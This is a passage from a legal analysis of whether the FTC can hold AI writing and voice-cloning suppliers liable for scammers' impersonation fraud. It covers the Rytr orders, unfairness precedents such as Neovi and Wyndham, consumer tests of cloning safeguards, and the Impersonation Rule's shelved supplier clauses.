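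They found that the complaint fitted none of these. Rytr had created no deceptive marketing material. Its tool was not inherently deceptive, because the FTC had acknowledged that a user could get an editable first draft from it. The FTC's closest allegation on knowledge was that Rytr's records showed users generating hundreds or thousands of reviews. It had never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone had used those reviews to deceive, or had even published them.

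They wrote that the complaint contained no facts showing injury or likely injury, which was enough to defeat the unfairness count. They added that the agency had offered no evidence that the feature had virtually no legitimate use, and that its own description of a quick and easy writing tool contradicted that claim. They did not dispute that readers of fake reviews could not avoid the harm.

The FTC reopened the Rytr case because of White House policy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan, and the plan, released that July, directed the FTC to review its past orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the plan also covered investigations begun under the Biden administration. The plan adds little to the legal argument, though, because the commissioners reasoned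 that the Rytr order burdened innovation unduly because Rytr had broken no law. If they were wrong about Section 5, the policy conclusion loses its stated basis. The plan also doesn't give AI companies a general exemption. In their Rytr decision, the commissioners cited the case against DoNotPay, which had misled consumers about what its AI service could do, as the kind they would continue to bring.

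### Pencils and ready-made reviews

Ferguson's best-known argument is that the 2024 theory would condemn pencils, paper, printers, word processors and billboards, since somebody could use any of them for false advertising. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's *Sony* decision, which held that a maker of video recorders was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The FTC repeated the list of pencils and printers in 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* quotes the agency's consumer protection director as saying that condemning a technology because of potential misuse is inconsistent with the law.

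The reply is that Rytr, unlike a pencil, writes the review. In a comment to the FTC, Consumer Reports (2024) described Rytr's feature as designed to create unlimited reviews from limited input. Truth in Advertising (2024), another consumer group, stressed that a user could enter only a product name and get back a detailed, wholly fabricated review. If the shampoo review praised results that the user had never mentioned, Rytr's software had invented them. On this view, Rytr looks more like Winsted, which wrote the labels, than like a company that sells blank ones. The pen-point case also supports this comparison, since the manufacturer stamped the false name at a customer's request.

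Holyoak answered that the user chose the tone, could edit the draft, and decided whether to post it. These choices distinguish a draft from a label, which reaches the shopper exactly as the manufacturer printed it. A first draft with invented details harms nobody if an honest reviewer corrects it. The dispute therefore depends on what most subscribers did with their drafts, which the FTC could have tried to find out. A pencil is a poor comparison for software that makes up facts, but the majority still needed evidence that those facts had reached consumers.

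Voice cloning differs in what the software contributes. In the grandmother's call, the scammer wrote the words and the software supplied the false identity. But the identity is false only if the person whose voice is cloned hasn't agreed. A narrator who clones his own voice to record an audiobook gets the same kind of output from the same product without deceiving anyone.

### Three suppliers under the 2025 test

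If a developer's chatbot wrote the fake bank officer's script, only knowledge could make the developer liable, because its marketing is not part of the scam and its model has many honest uses. General awareness that criminals use chatbots is probably insufficient, because the FTC's wording concerns what the supplier knows about the person it supplies. But the developer could be liable if, for example, the police told it that a particular account belonged to a scam ring and it kept serving that account. If the developer instead provides the model underneath the toolmaker's product, its customer is the toolmaker, and it would need reason to know that the toolmaker was going to violate Section 5. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download has no accounts to monitor and may never learn who uses it.

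The toolmaker is nearly as safe from liability before it receives the 25 complaints. Forty scammers among 200,000 subscribers do not make a voice-cloning product inherently deceptive. Heavy use wouldn't prove knowledge either, since Rytr's usage records did not. The contents of an account would be better evidence for the FTC. If a subscriber had typed "this is the fraud department of your bank" several hundred times in a dozen strangers' voices, and the toolmaker's staff had seen it, they would have reason to know. The test therefore gives firms some incentive not to check what their customers type. The words "reason to know" reduce that incentive, but how much depends on whether a court would expect a $10 service to read its customers' scripts.

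The complaints make the toolmaker's case much more like Waltham. If a complaint identifies the account, or gives staff enough detail to trace it, every later renewal of the monthly subscription is a fresh supply to a person the toolmaker has reason to think is a scammer. On average, each of the forty scammers cheated seven or eight people. If every complaint concerned a different scammer and arrived just after that scammer's first victim lost money, about 160 of the 300 victims would have lost their money after the toolmaker had notice. The toolmaker would still not know about the other 15 scammers, and the FTC would struggle to hold it responsible for them.

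Vague complaints are a harder case. "Someone cloned my voice with your product" does not identify a subscriber, and the toolmaker could fairly say it doesn't know whom to cut off. The FTC would answer that Waltham was not allowed to ignore complaints either. But Waltham had only one licensee to watch and a contract that let it veto the advertisements. The toolmaker has 200,000 customers, and the example mentions no such right. Its position would be stronger if it had investigated each complaint within days, and much weaker if nobody had opened them.

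A seller that advertises a kit for faking bank calls would be liable on every branch of the test. Suppose the kit contains the voice of a reassuring "security officer" and a script about suspicious transactions, with a blank for the bank's name. The script is deceptive material that the caller repeats to consumers. The kit has no real use except impersonation, and the blank does not protect the seller, just as blank spaces did not protect the maker of the punchboards. The advertisement proves that the seller knew what the kit was for. Ferguson's own comparison to *Grokster* supports this result. In that case, the Supreme Court held that the makers of file-sharing software could be liable for distributing it with the aim of promoting infringement, even though it had lawful uses. A disclaimer such as "for training purposes only" is unlikely to protect the seller of a product whose whole design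 contradicts it.

### How much the settlement and its reversal bind anyone

The 2024 order was a consent order. The commissioners found only "reason to believe" that Rytr had broken the law, no judge examined the theory, and a court would not treat the settlement as precedent on what Section 5 means. Other companies still read such orders and adjust their behaviour. Holyoak complained that the majority was using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

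Her complaint also applies in part to the 2025 order. Rytr consented to it, nobody argued the other side before the agency, and again no court reviewed the reasoning. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency's reading. In a contested case they would start with the appeal decisions on labels, prices, punchboards and clocks, and give the FTC's views as much weight as their reasoning justifies.

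The reversal is still useful to defendants. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability* describes it as guidance that marketers can use to argue against broad versions of the theory. A later Commission could return to the 2024 position, since Section 5 has not changed, but it would have to explain why, and defendants would cite the 2025 order against it.

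The same document also commits the FTC to the view that a supplier of a neutral tool is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the tool to deceive. Even the commissioners most sceptical of the Rytr case accepted this standard. Ferguson pointed out that the agency had moved to it in its Impersonation Rule work, where it dropped a supplier clause with no knowledge requirement and proposed one that had it. A future Commission could therefore sue a toolmaker without reviving the 2024 theory if it had evidence, which the Rytr complaint lacked, that the deception happened and that the company had notice of it. In the example, the 300 victims and the 25 complaints could supply both. The toolmaker's best remaining defence would be Swindle's argument that a firm which knowingly helps a liar, without lying itself, is only an aider and abettor.

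## Unfairness: selling a tool without safeguards

Unfairness gives the FTC an answer to Swindle's argument, because the agency would not have to treat the scammers' lies as the toolmaker's own. It would argue that selling a voice-cloning product without a proper consent check is a harmful practice even if the toolmaker never deceived anyone. The FTC would still have to prove all three elements of unfairness, relying on decisions about cheques, phone records and hotel computers.

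### The website that printed anyone's cheques

The closest precedent comes from the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. From 2000 to 2006 the company Neovi ran Qchex.com, where users created cheques and sent them by post or email. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, Judge McKeown (2010) wrote that users signed up with a name, an email address, a password and a click on a link. They then typed in a bank account's details, a payee and an amount. Qchex turned these into a cheque that met US banking rules and needed no signature, and an affiliated company's staff printed and posted the paper ones. For most of the time the site operated, nobody checked that the account belonged to the user. The necessary account details appear on every cheque a person sends, as the law professor Eric Goldman (2010) pointed out in *FTC Busts Check-Issuing Website for Unfair Practices*.

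Over six years Qchex froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. One woman received a $4,000 Qchex cheque, supposedly a gift from a man she had met online. He suggested she keep $1,000 and wire the rest to a friend in Nigeria. The cheque turned out to be worthless, and she owed the $3,000 and the bank's fees. Qchex received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls about unauthorised cheques, and victims of the fraud included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

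The company said it had acted responsibly. It had a monitoring system, which its staff seldom used, and it printed a warning on each cheque that it could not verify the payment. In 2005 it began depositing between three and twenty cents in a user's bank account and asking the user to report the amount. This did test access to the account, but it skipped users who already had balances, covered only one bank account per user and did not apply to emailed cheques. It ended in April 2006, when the payment firm that ran it withdrew. A toolmaker with a token consent check should expect a court to look for similar gaps.

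Neovi's main defence was about causation. It argued that only users created cheques, since nothing happened until a user entered information. McKeown replied that, by this logic, a publishing house does not create books, because authors supply the words. A violation can have more than one perpetrator. A firm causes injury if its practices contribute to somebody else's fraud and the injury is a predictable result, and the FTC need not prove that the firm actually knew of the harm. Qchex had plenty of warning anyway, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the start.

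The court said it was holding Qchex liable for its own conduct, creating and delivering unverified cheques, and not for aiding and abetting. It took no position on whether the FTC Act covers those who merely assist. That reasoning largely avoids Swindle's objection.

The court easily found the other elements of unfairness. It rejected the defence that thieves who already had the account numbers might have used them elsewhere. Victims could not fully undo the damage by complaining to their banks, because some never noticed the withdrawals and the rest lost time and access to their money. On benefits, the FTC's expert, a law professor, said that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely. Neovi answered with a short declaration from one of its executives, which the trial judge dismissed as self-serving, and the FTC won without a trial. A toolmaker with good evidence of the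 benefits to its honest customers would do better on this element.

### Phone records and hotel computers

Two other appeal decisions deal with arguments that Neovi did not make. The first, *FTC v. Accusearch, Inc* (Hartz, 2009), concerned a website, Abika.com, that sold lists of the calls to and from a phone number. Outside researchers obtained the lists. Federal law barred phone companies from releasing them without the customer's consent, so somebody nearly always had to lie or steal to get them. Accusearch, which ran the site, argued that it had broken no law itself. The Tenth Circuit held that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. A toolmaker therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that no statute requires a consent check.

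The injuries in that case were not all financial. According to the FTC's *District Court Bars Sale of Consumers' Telephone Records to Third Parties* (2008), the trial judge found that some victims faced serious risks from stalkers and abusers, while others paid to change carriers. But the decision is of limited use against a toolmaker, because Accusearch did not dispute the elements of unfairness on appeal. It relied more on its claim to immunity as an online service, which failed. Its product also had almost no lawful source, which made it closer to a punchboard than to a voice-cloning subscription.

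*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), reproduced in the Center on Law and Security's *CLE Materials for Confronting the Emerging Cyber Threat* (2016), involved a hotel group whose product was lawful. Hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details of more than 619,000 consumers. The FTC put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more. It alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points and that the username and password for one hotel's system were both "micros".

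Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. The Third Circuit knew of no authority for this and held that a firm can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. Wyndham had not claimed that the break-ins were unforeseeable, and that claim would have been hard to defend after the second one.

The ruling came early in the case, so the judges took the FTC's allegations as true and left open whether Wyndham's security failed the balancing test. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, LLC*, the parties settled that December, so no court decided that question. The victims were also Wyndham's own customers, and the FTC said the company's privacy policy had misled them about security. The 300 scam victims, by contrast, had no dealings with the toolmaker.

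### How easily testers cloned a voice

For Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, testers tried in March 2025 to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio, using products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The report found that four of the six firms failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement that the user had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

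The other two firms had somewhat better safeguards. NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, which the testers faked by playing a clip from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which is hard to fake unless the user first clones the speaker's voice with another service, so its protection depends on the checks at rival firms. Claburn reported in The Register that four of the firms opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address, about as much information as Qchex had required.

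Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample, relied on what firms reported about themselves and received no reply from some of them. The study also could not show how many scammers used these products, so it is evidence about safeguards, not injury. Consumer Reports concluded only that products with minimal safeguards may violate existing consumer protection law. It later asked the FTC to investigate such firms under Section 5, a campaign it described in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

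Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that ElevenLabs had since partnered with Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes. Detection may help people who receive suspicious calls, but it does not establish that the person whose voice was cloned agreed to it.

On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, reports a newer test that covers only this company. Speechify had begun prompting users to read a script aloud, but it accepted a recording with different words, and users could skip the prompt by uploading a file. The service then read out a script in which a frightened grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail. The federation argues that the 2025 test had put Speechify on notice, and that requiring a live recording from the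 voice's owner was feasible and reasonably priced. The complaint has weaker evidence of injury, because it mostly describes what victims of a clone may suffer. If Speechify added the script prompt in response to the earlier criticism, it made the same mistake as Qchex, whose deposit test did not stop most of the fraud.

### Applying the elements to the toolmaker

The hypothetical toolmaker's best argument on causation is that Qchex did more, because it mailed the false cheques itself, while the toolmaker only gives the scammer an audio file to use in a call. But the Ninth Circuit also relied on Qchex making the cheques look genuine to the people who received them, and the cloned voice likewise makes the call sound genuine to the grandmother.

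The difference in scale is a harder problem for the FTC. More than half the money drawn through Qchex came from accounts it later froze, whereas one in 5,000 of the toolmaker's subscribers is a scammer, and the company has received 25 complaints. A court might well decide that the harm was not a predictable result of selling the product until the complaints began to arrive. After the 2025 test, though, a firm that relies on a ticked box could hardly claim that it had never considered misuse.

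Losses of $9,000 each to 300 people are clearly substantial. The FTC would have difficulty showing which product made the voices, since the victims only heard them. In the Qchex case, much of the proof came from the company's own database, and the court accepted that nobody could count the fraudulent cheques exactly. The toolmaker's account records and saved audio could provide similar proof. If the company keeps neither, the FTC may be able to connect only a few victims to its product.

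The court in Neovi decided whether victims could have avoided the loss by asking if they had a free and informed choice. The grandmother never chose the toolmaker and could not have known that it existed. The advice to ring back is also less protective than it sounds. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) describes Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer who told a Senate panel that he had nearly wired money after a call from his tearful "son". He avoided the loss because his real son happened to ring him before he sent it.

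The benefits depend on how the FTC defines the practice. The toolmaker's subscribers pay $24 million a year, so they presumably value the product at that much or more. If the practice is selling voice cloning at all, $2.7 million in losses cannot outweigh that benefit. If the practice is selling it without a consent check, honest subscribers would keep the product either way, so the losses need only be weighed against the cost of the check. Neovi offers some support for both views. The court described the practice narrowly, as creating and delivering unverified cheques, but considered the usefulness of the whole website when it assessed benefits. The Wyndham court more clearly compared the expected harm at a given level of security with what stronger security would cost consumers. That comparison fits better here because the FTC would want the toolmaker to add a check, not to close.

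### What a consent check would cost and save

Suppose a check costs $1 for each of the 200,000 subscribers, or $200,000 in total, and the scammers stole the $2.7 million within a year. If the checks stop half the fraud, they prevent $1.35 million in losses, nearly seven times their cost. Even if the toolmaker had to check six cloned voices per subscriber, the losses prevented would exceed the cost.

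A consent check would probably prevent less than half of the losses. Someone posing as a bank officer can use his own voice or that of a consenting friend. The check mainly targets callers posing as relatives, who took $1.08 million, and stopping all of their calls would prevent 40 per cent of the losses. Preventing half would require another safeguard, such as verifying subscribers' identities, which might also deter some of the fake bank officers.

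If the check stops only a tenth of the fraud, equal to a quarter of the fake-relative losses, it prevents $270,000 in losses. That is only $70,000 more than the check costs. The check breaks even if it stops about 7 per cent of the fraud.

The result is much more sensitive to how many honest users leave. Suppose 10,000 honest users, about 5 per cent, give up because the check is a nuisance, and each loses $60 a year in value beyond what they were paying. That adds $600,000 to the cost.

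| Fraud stopped | Honest users who leave | Losses prevented | Cost of the check | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | $1,350,000 | $200,000 | $1,150,000 gain |
| A tenth | None | $270,000 | $200,000 | $70,000 gain |
| Half | 10,000 | $1,350,000 | $800,000 | $550,000 gain |
| A tenth | 10,000 | $270,000 | $800,000 | $530,000 loss |

The gain from a weak check disappears once about 1,170 honest subscribers leave, or roughly one in 170, while the gain from a strong check lasts until more than 19,000 leave. The $60 is a guess, and the FTC would need better evidence, perhaps from firms such as Descript that already require a spoken statement. The toolmaker might want to count its lost revenue instead. Losing 10,000 subscribers would cost it $1.2 million a year, just enough to make the check a net loss if it stops half the fraud. But that overstates the harm, since the people who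 leave can spend the money on something else.

Scammers can also switch tools, and if all forty move to a product with no check, the toolmaker's check protects nobody. That possibility limits how much good a single order can do, but it probably would not defeat a claim. The Ninth Circuit refused to excuse Qchex on the ground that someone else might have harmed its victims.

### Objections

Two appeal courts have rejected the objection that a stranger's crime breaks the chain of causation. Wyndham's lawyers warned that the FTC would soon be regulating the locks on hotel room doors and suing supermarkets over banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped should hardly expect immunity. The toolmaker could make the banana peel argument more fairly than Wyndham did, because it has 300 victims among millions of possible calls, but its position weakens with each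 complaint it ignores.

A second objection is that the harm is speculative, which is why the FTC abandoned its unfairness count against Rytr. A case that relied only on how quickly a tester cloned a colleague would have much the same weakness, which tracing actual victims would remove.

Companies also warn that liability will discourage innovation. The balancing test already accounts for this, and the remedy can be narrow. The order against Qchex, for example, let it keep issuing cheques if it verified them. The concern is still fair for small firms, which have fewer subscribers to share the cost of building a safeguard, and for orders that specify a method, which can become outdated. If the FTC had required a spoken consent statement a few years ago, a scammer could now defeat it by faking the statement with a second cloning product.

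The current FTC leadership does not generally object to unfairness claims against firms that facilitate fraud. Mufarrige told advertisers in May 2026 that the agency was targeting companies that facilitate dishonest merchants' use of the payment system, and cited a $5 million settlement with the payment firm Paddle over allegedly unfair practices. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010) also supports such cases. There, a payment processor lost after handling debits while "knowing or consciously avoiding knowing" that consumers had not authorised them. That description might fit a toolmaker with 25 unopened complaints, but it would not fit one that had received none. Suing the second toolmaker would be the sort of novel application that Mufarrige said the agency would avoid.

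Fair notice is the strongest remaining objection. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which precautions Section 5 required. The court held that, under a civil law governing business conduct, it was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee a court finding its conduct unfair. The court also noted that the FTC had published a guidebook in 2007 advising against many of the alleged practices, and that Wyndham kept suffering break-ins. A toolmaker could answer that a private organisation's test gives less warning than an agency guidebook, and that the FTC's retreat in the Rytr case suggested it had lost interest in AI writing and voice tools. That defence would be respectable for a firm that had users tick a box and had heard of no misuse. The 25 complaints would weaken it by putting the firm on notice, roughly as the second break-in did for Wyndham.

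### Models that anyone can download

The argument is much harder to make when no firm is running a service. Some developers release a voice model openly, posting the trained model's files so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer may receive complaints, but there is no scammer's account for it to close. The causation ruling against Qchex rested partly on the company having "created and controlled" the system, and a developer no longer controls its model once it has released the files.

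A consent check also does little here. If the released software includes one, a scammer with some skill can delete it or find a copy with the check already removed. The calculation that favoured requiring a check from the toolmaker then fails, because the check may prevent almost no losses. The FTC would have to challenge the release itself, which again means weighing the harm against everything the model does for researchers, disabled users and small firms. The statute also counts benefits to competition, and free models help new toolmakers compete with established ones.

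Before release, the developer can still hold back the part of the model that copies a voice from a short sample, or build in a watermark, an inaudible mark that identifies the audio as synthetic. Axios reported that Consumer Reports had recommended watermarking along with spoken consent statements. A developer that advertised its release as a way to clone anyone would be in a worse position than one that had taken these steps. But a watermark helps only if the phone company, the bank or the victim's handset checks for it, and a downloader may be able to remove it.

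A toolmaker that sells a $10 subscription built on a downloaded model gets no such protection. It manages the accounts, takes the payments and receives the complaints, and it can add a check to its own service whatever the original developer did. Most of the forty scammers presumably pay for the subscription because running a model themselves is more trouble. If free models become as easy to use, a check on the paid product will prevent less fraud, and the FTC's case against the toolmaker will weaken along with its case against the developer.

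## The FTC's rules on impersonation and on helping telemarketers

The cases against Rytr and Qchex both relied on Section 5's general language, so the FTC had to argue each time that the conduct was deceptive or unfair. When an FTC rule bans a practice, the agency only has to prove that the defendant did what the rule describes. Two of its rules matter for impersonation scams. The Impersonation Rule bans posing as a business or a government body, and the FTC has twice proposed and then shelved a clause extending it to suppliers. The Telemarketing Sales Rule governs selling by phone and already makes some helpers liable.

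### What the Impersonation Rule forbids

The FTC's final rule on impersonation, published in the Federal Register (2024), makes it an unfair or deceptive practice to "materially and falsely pose as, directly or by implication," a government entity, a business, or an officer of either. The rule also prohibits materially misrepresenting an affiliation with any of them, including by claiming their endorsement or sponsorship. Both prohibitions apply only to conduct in or affecting commerce.

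The FTC's impersonation rule does not require an intent to deceive. The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, an anti-spam industry group, asked the FTC to use the definition of criminal impersonation, which would have limited the rule to people who acted with clear intent. The FTC refused because Section 5 has no such requirement.

The phrase "by implication" covers a caller who never names a company. The FTC's examples include a caller claiming to be from "card member services" and a web address that begins "rnicrosoft", in which "rn" looks like "m". A scammer who says only "this is the fraud department" is therefore posing as a business, even if the victim names the bank.

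The definitions are broad. "Officer" covers executives, officials, employees and agents. "Government" covers federal, state, local and tribal bodies. "Business" covers any entity that provides goods or services, including a charity. Although the FTC generally cannot sue a genuine charity, it can sue a scammer who pretends to be one.

"Materially" limits the rule to false claims that would probably influence which goods or services people choose, or how they deal with them. The FTC added this word and the reference to commerce after critics objected to its first draft. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, argued that the draft would make it illegal to attend a Halloween party dressed as an FTC commissioner or a Microsoft executive. William MacLeod, another commenter, worried about fictional characters in television advertisements. The FTC declined to copy its deception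 policy statement into the rule, but explained that a court must still find that the claim would mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. An obvious AI parody of a bank's chief executive is therefore outside the rule.

### The bank officer, the grandson and the celebrity

The rule clearly applies to the 180 victims in the example who thought they were speaking to their bank, and so covers $1.62 million of the losses. The caller posed as a bank's employee, and moving one's savings is conduct regarding a banking service. It makes no difference whether the caller cloned a real employee's voice, used a synthetic one or spoke in his own.

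The other 120 victims thought they were speaking to a relative. The rule does not cover their $1.08 million in losses, because a grandson is neither a business nor a government officer. But scammers who run this fraud often bring a second person into the call. If the "grandson" hands the phone to a man who claims to be the arresting officer or the defence lawyer, the scammers have posed as a government officer or a member of a law firm, and the FTC could apply the rule to the same theft.

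The advertisements with the cloned celebrity also seem to fall outside the rule, unless they claim a link to a real company. Students at Rutgers Law School told the FTC that leaving out celebrities and influencers would be a "grave oversight". They also pointed out that posing as a former official is not posing as an official, a gap that a scammer imitating a retired general's voice could use.

### The first supplier clause

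The FTC's original draft, in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2022), contained a one-sentence supplier clause that made it unlawful to provide "the means and instrumentalities" for a violation of the two prohibitions. The FTC gave the example of a person who impersonates nobody but makes and sells fake Internal Revenue Service (IRS) special agent badges that others can use to impersonate agents.

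In explaining the clause, the FTC relied on the "knowledge or reason to expect" standard from the Shell decision, but it left any mention of knowledge out of the clause itself. Read literally, the clause could have covered an internet provider that unknowingly carried a scammer's email.

Supporters of the clause argued that foreign scammers beyond the reach of American courts still buy services from American companies. The American Bankers Association, whose members are among the businesses that scammers most often imitate, urged the FTC to adopt the clause unchanged. The state attorneys general, through their national association, wanted liability for a company that gives impersonators substantial help and knew or should have known what they were doing. Erik M. Pelton & Associates, a trademark law firm, proposed a procedure for notifying service providers that scammers were using them. Under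 that approach, the 25 complaints the toolmaker received would matter more than any other fact about its conduct.

Most commenters who addressed the clause supported the idea but wanted the FTC to limit it. USTelecom, which represents phone and broadband companies, asked for the words "knowledge or reason to expect". The Consumer Technology Association wanted to limit the clause to companies that know, or consciously avoid knowing, that they are making representations that others use for impersonation fraud. NCTA, the cable industry's association, wanted the narrowest clause. It argued that the thing supplied must itself be deceptive, like a counterfeit badge, and that the supplier must actually know of its intended use. A general voice-cloning product would almost never meet that test, even if its seller had received many complaints.

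The FTC left the clause out of the final rule, saying it needed further analysis. The agency also said it knew of no other rule that identified a means and instrumentalities violation.

### The second supplier clause

On the day it published the final rule, the FTC proposed a new version in a separate Federal Register notice (2024). Under this version, a supplier would be liable if it had "knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use its product or service for unlawful impersonation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, gave an example of how it might apply to AI: a developer who knew or should have known that scammers would use its software, designed to generate deepfakes of IRS officials, to deceive people about their taxes.

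Khan's example is easier than the toolmaker's case because software designed to imitate tax officials, much like the fake badge, has few honest uses. The wording did not settle how to treat a product that clones any voice. With 200,000 subscribers, the toolmaker can be practically certain that somebody will use the product for fraud. If that certainty counts as "reason to know," every seller of voice cloning would break the rule by staying in business. If the words refer to a particular sale to a particular customer, the toolmaker is liable only for accounts it had reason to suspect. The second reading is more sensible and matches the standard the FTC later set out in the Rytr case, but the commenters had good reason to ask for it to be written into the rule.

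In a footnote to the notice, the FTC said that it does not always allege knowledge when it sues a supplier under Section 5, and cited examples including its 2008 complaint against CyberSpy Software, a spyware seller. A company could therefore reasonably wonder whether the new clause described existing law or narrowed it.

Six organisations requested a hearing and listed facts they disputed (Federal Register, December 2024). The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet, which represents technology executives, questioned whether the clause would oblige companies to police their customers, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful products. The FTC had said the proposal would impose no compliance costs because knowingly supplying impersonators was already illegal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, disputed both the cost estimate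 and the claim that the law would stay the same. TechFreedom, a think tank, suggested that Section 230 might protect some AI tools.

The FTC's position on costs is hard to defend. A company that is liable for what it has reason to know needs someone to read its complaints and close accounts. The toolmaker, with 25 complaints, could do this in a few days. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would need a department, although many large companies already have one.

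The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, made the more fundamental objection that the record contained no example of a supplier passing on a false representation, which it considered an essential part of the theory. The FTC needed signs that the practice was prevalent. It had plenty of evidence that impersonation was common, but much less that suppliers were knowingly equipping impersonators. Commenters had listed services that scammers use, from payment processors to rented office space, but those lists did not show that the suppliers knew about the scams.

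In the notice published on 26 December, the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the supplier clause "at this time", giving no reason beyond further consideration. This made the hearing much simpler, because every factual dispute that the six organisations had raised concerned that clause, and no disputed facts remained for cross-examination. The timing was awkward because the commissioners had finalised the Rytr order, which rested partly on the same theory, only ten days earlier.

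According to the FTC, the decision did not make it legal to equip an impersonator, because Section 5 already forbids that. The agency lost the quicker refunds and first-offence penalties that come with a rule. Andreessen Horowitz would say that the FTC lost nothing because the theory was never that broad. No court has decided which view is right for a voice-cloning company.

### The ban on impersonating individuals

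The same March 2024 proposal included a ban on posing as an individual, which the FTC defined as a person, entity or party, "whether real or fictitious", that is not a business or a government. Including fictitious individuals matters because many romance scammers invent the person they pretend to be. The FTC confirmed in a note that voice cloning falls under the rule when a scammer uses it for the kinds of impersonation the rule covers.

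The ban on impersonating individuals had wide support. AARP, which represents older Americans, described romance scams and scams in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble as the most insidious frauds, because they combine emotional devastation with heavy losses. Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association both opposed the supplier clause but supported this ban. It places no burden on honest technology companies, because it applies to the scammer.

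The FTC's figures for 2019 through 2023 show how different the two main frauds are.

| Fraud | Reports | Reported losses | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as family or a friend | 152,696 | about $339 million | about $2,200 |
| Romance scams | 307,370 | about $4.98 billion | about $16,200 |

The median loss to a fake relative or friend was lower still, between $614 and $800 in each quarter of 2022 and 2023. In the example, each fake-relative victim lost $9,000, more than ten times as much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other advocacy groups suggested that victims report these frauds less often because the deception is so personal. That seems plausible, but underreporting affects the count of victims more clearly than the typical loss.

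The draft also had a weakness that the FTC did not address. It kept the existing definition of "materially", which concerns a person's conduct regarding goods or services. A grandmother tricked into sending bail money is not obviously buying either. The FTC plainly intended to cover her, since it named grandparent scams as a reason for the proposal, and a court might accept that bail or legal help is a service. The FTC could have removed the doubt by adding a few words to the definition.

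The FTC scheduled the hearing for 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, with Administrative Law Judge Jay Himes presiding. Nine organisations were due to speak, and no factual disputes remained. Nearly two years later, the ban is still a proposal. In September, the FTC (2026) said it was considering an update to address platforms' role in impersonation scams, but it still described the rule as covering government and businesses.

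Oddly, the least controversial part of the proposal has not advanced. Objections to the supplier clause cannot explain the delay, because the FTC had already removed that clause. The FTC can still sue, under Section 5 or another rule that fits the facts, the scammers who posed as relatives of the 120 victims.

### Cases under the Impersonation Rule

By late October 2026, the FTC had secured more than $80 million in consumer redress and taken down 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). *Fake FTC Websites Target Unsuspecting Consumers* (Mendoza, 2026) reports 14 enforcement actions. After the rule's first year, the FTC had counted five cases and 13 websites.

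The website figure has little to do with litigation. The sites went offline after the FTC notified their domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses. Several commenters on the rule had wanted registrars to verify their customers' identities and disclose them to the FTC and to victims, but the agency refused to require this. The registrars' cooperation shows that a supplier can act on a specific complaint with little effort, though a federal regulator probably gets a faster answer than a small credit union would.

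Most of the money came from ordinary businesses that allegedly exaggerated their connections. The largest settlement appears to be with MediaAlpha, a company that collects the contact details of people shopping for health insurance and sells that information to telemarketers and others. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $45 million over allegations that included misleading claims of a connection to government. That is more than half of the $80 million, if the FTC counts the settlement in its total.

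Debt relief is another frequent subject of FTC cases. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, described a case against companies that allegedly promised to cut people's debts by up to 75 per cent. The FTC alleged that they collected millions of dollars in illegal advance fees, some as high as $10,000. The court issued a temporary restraining order and froze their assets. On 13 April 2026 the agency obtained another restraining order, in a California federal court, against a student loan debt relief company and its officers. According to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm newsletter, the agency brought that case under the Impersonation Rule, Section 5, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and a financial privacy statute.

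The FTC continues to bring impersonation suits of this type. In October 2026 it sued the operators of what it called a government impersonation scheme, alleging deceptive advertisements, misleading promises and fake reviews (FTC, 2026). It classified the case under imposter scams and travel.

Nothing in these announcements suggests that any defendant supplied AI tools to impersonators. The defendants allegedly made the false claims themselves. Under the current rule, the FTC can't add a toolmaker to such a case unless the toolmaker itself posed as a business or a government body. Otherwise, the agency would have to add a separate claim under Section 5 or use the Telemarketing Sales Rule.

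### Helping a telemarketer

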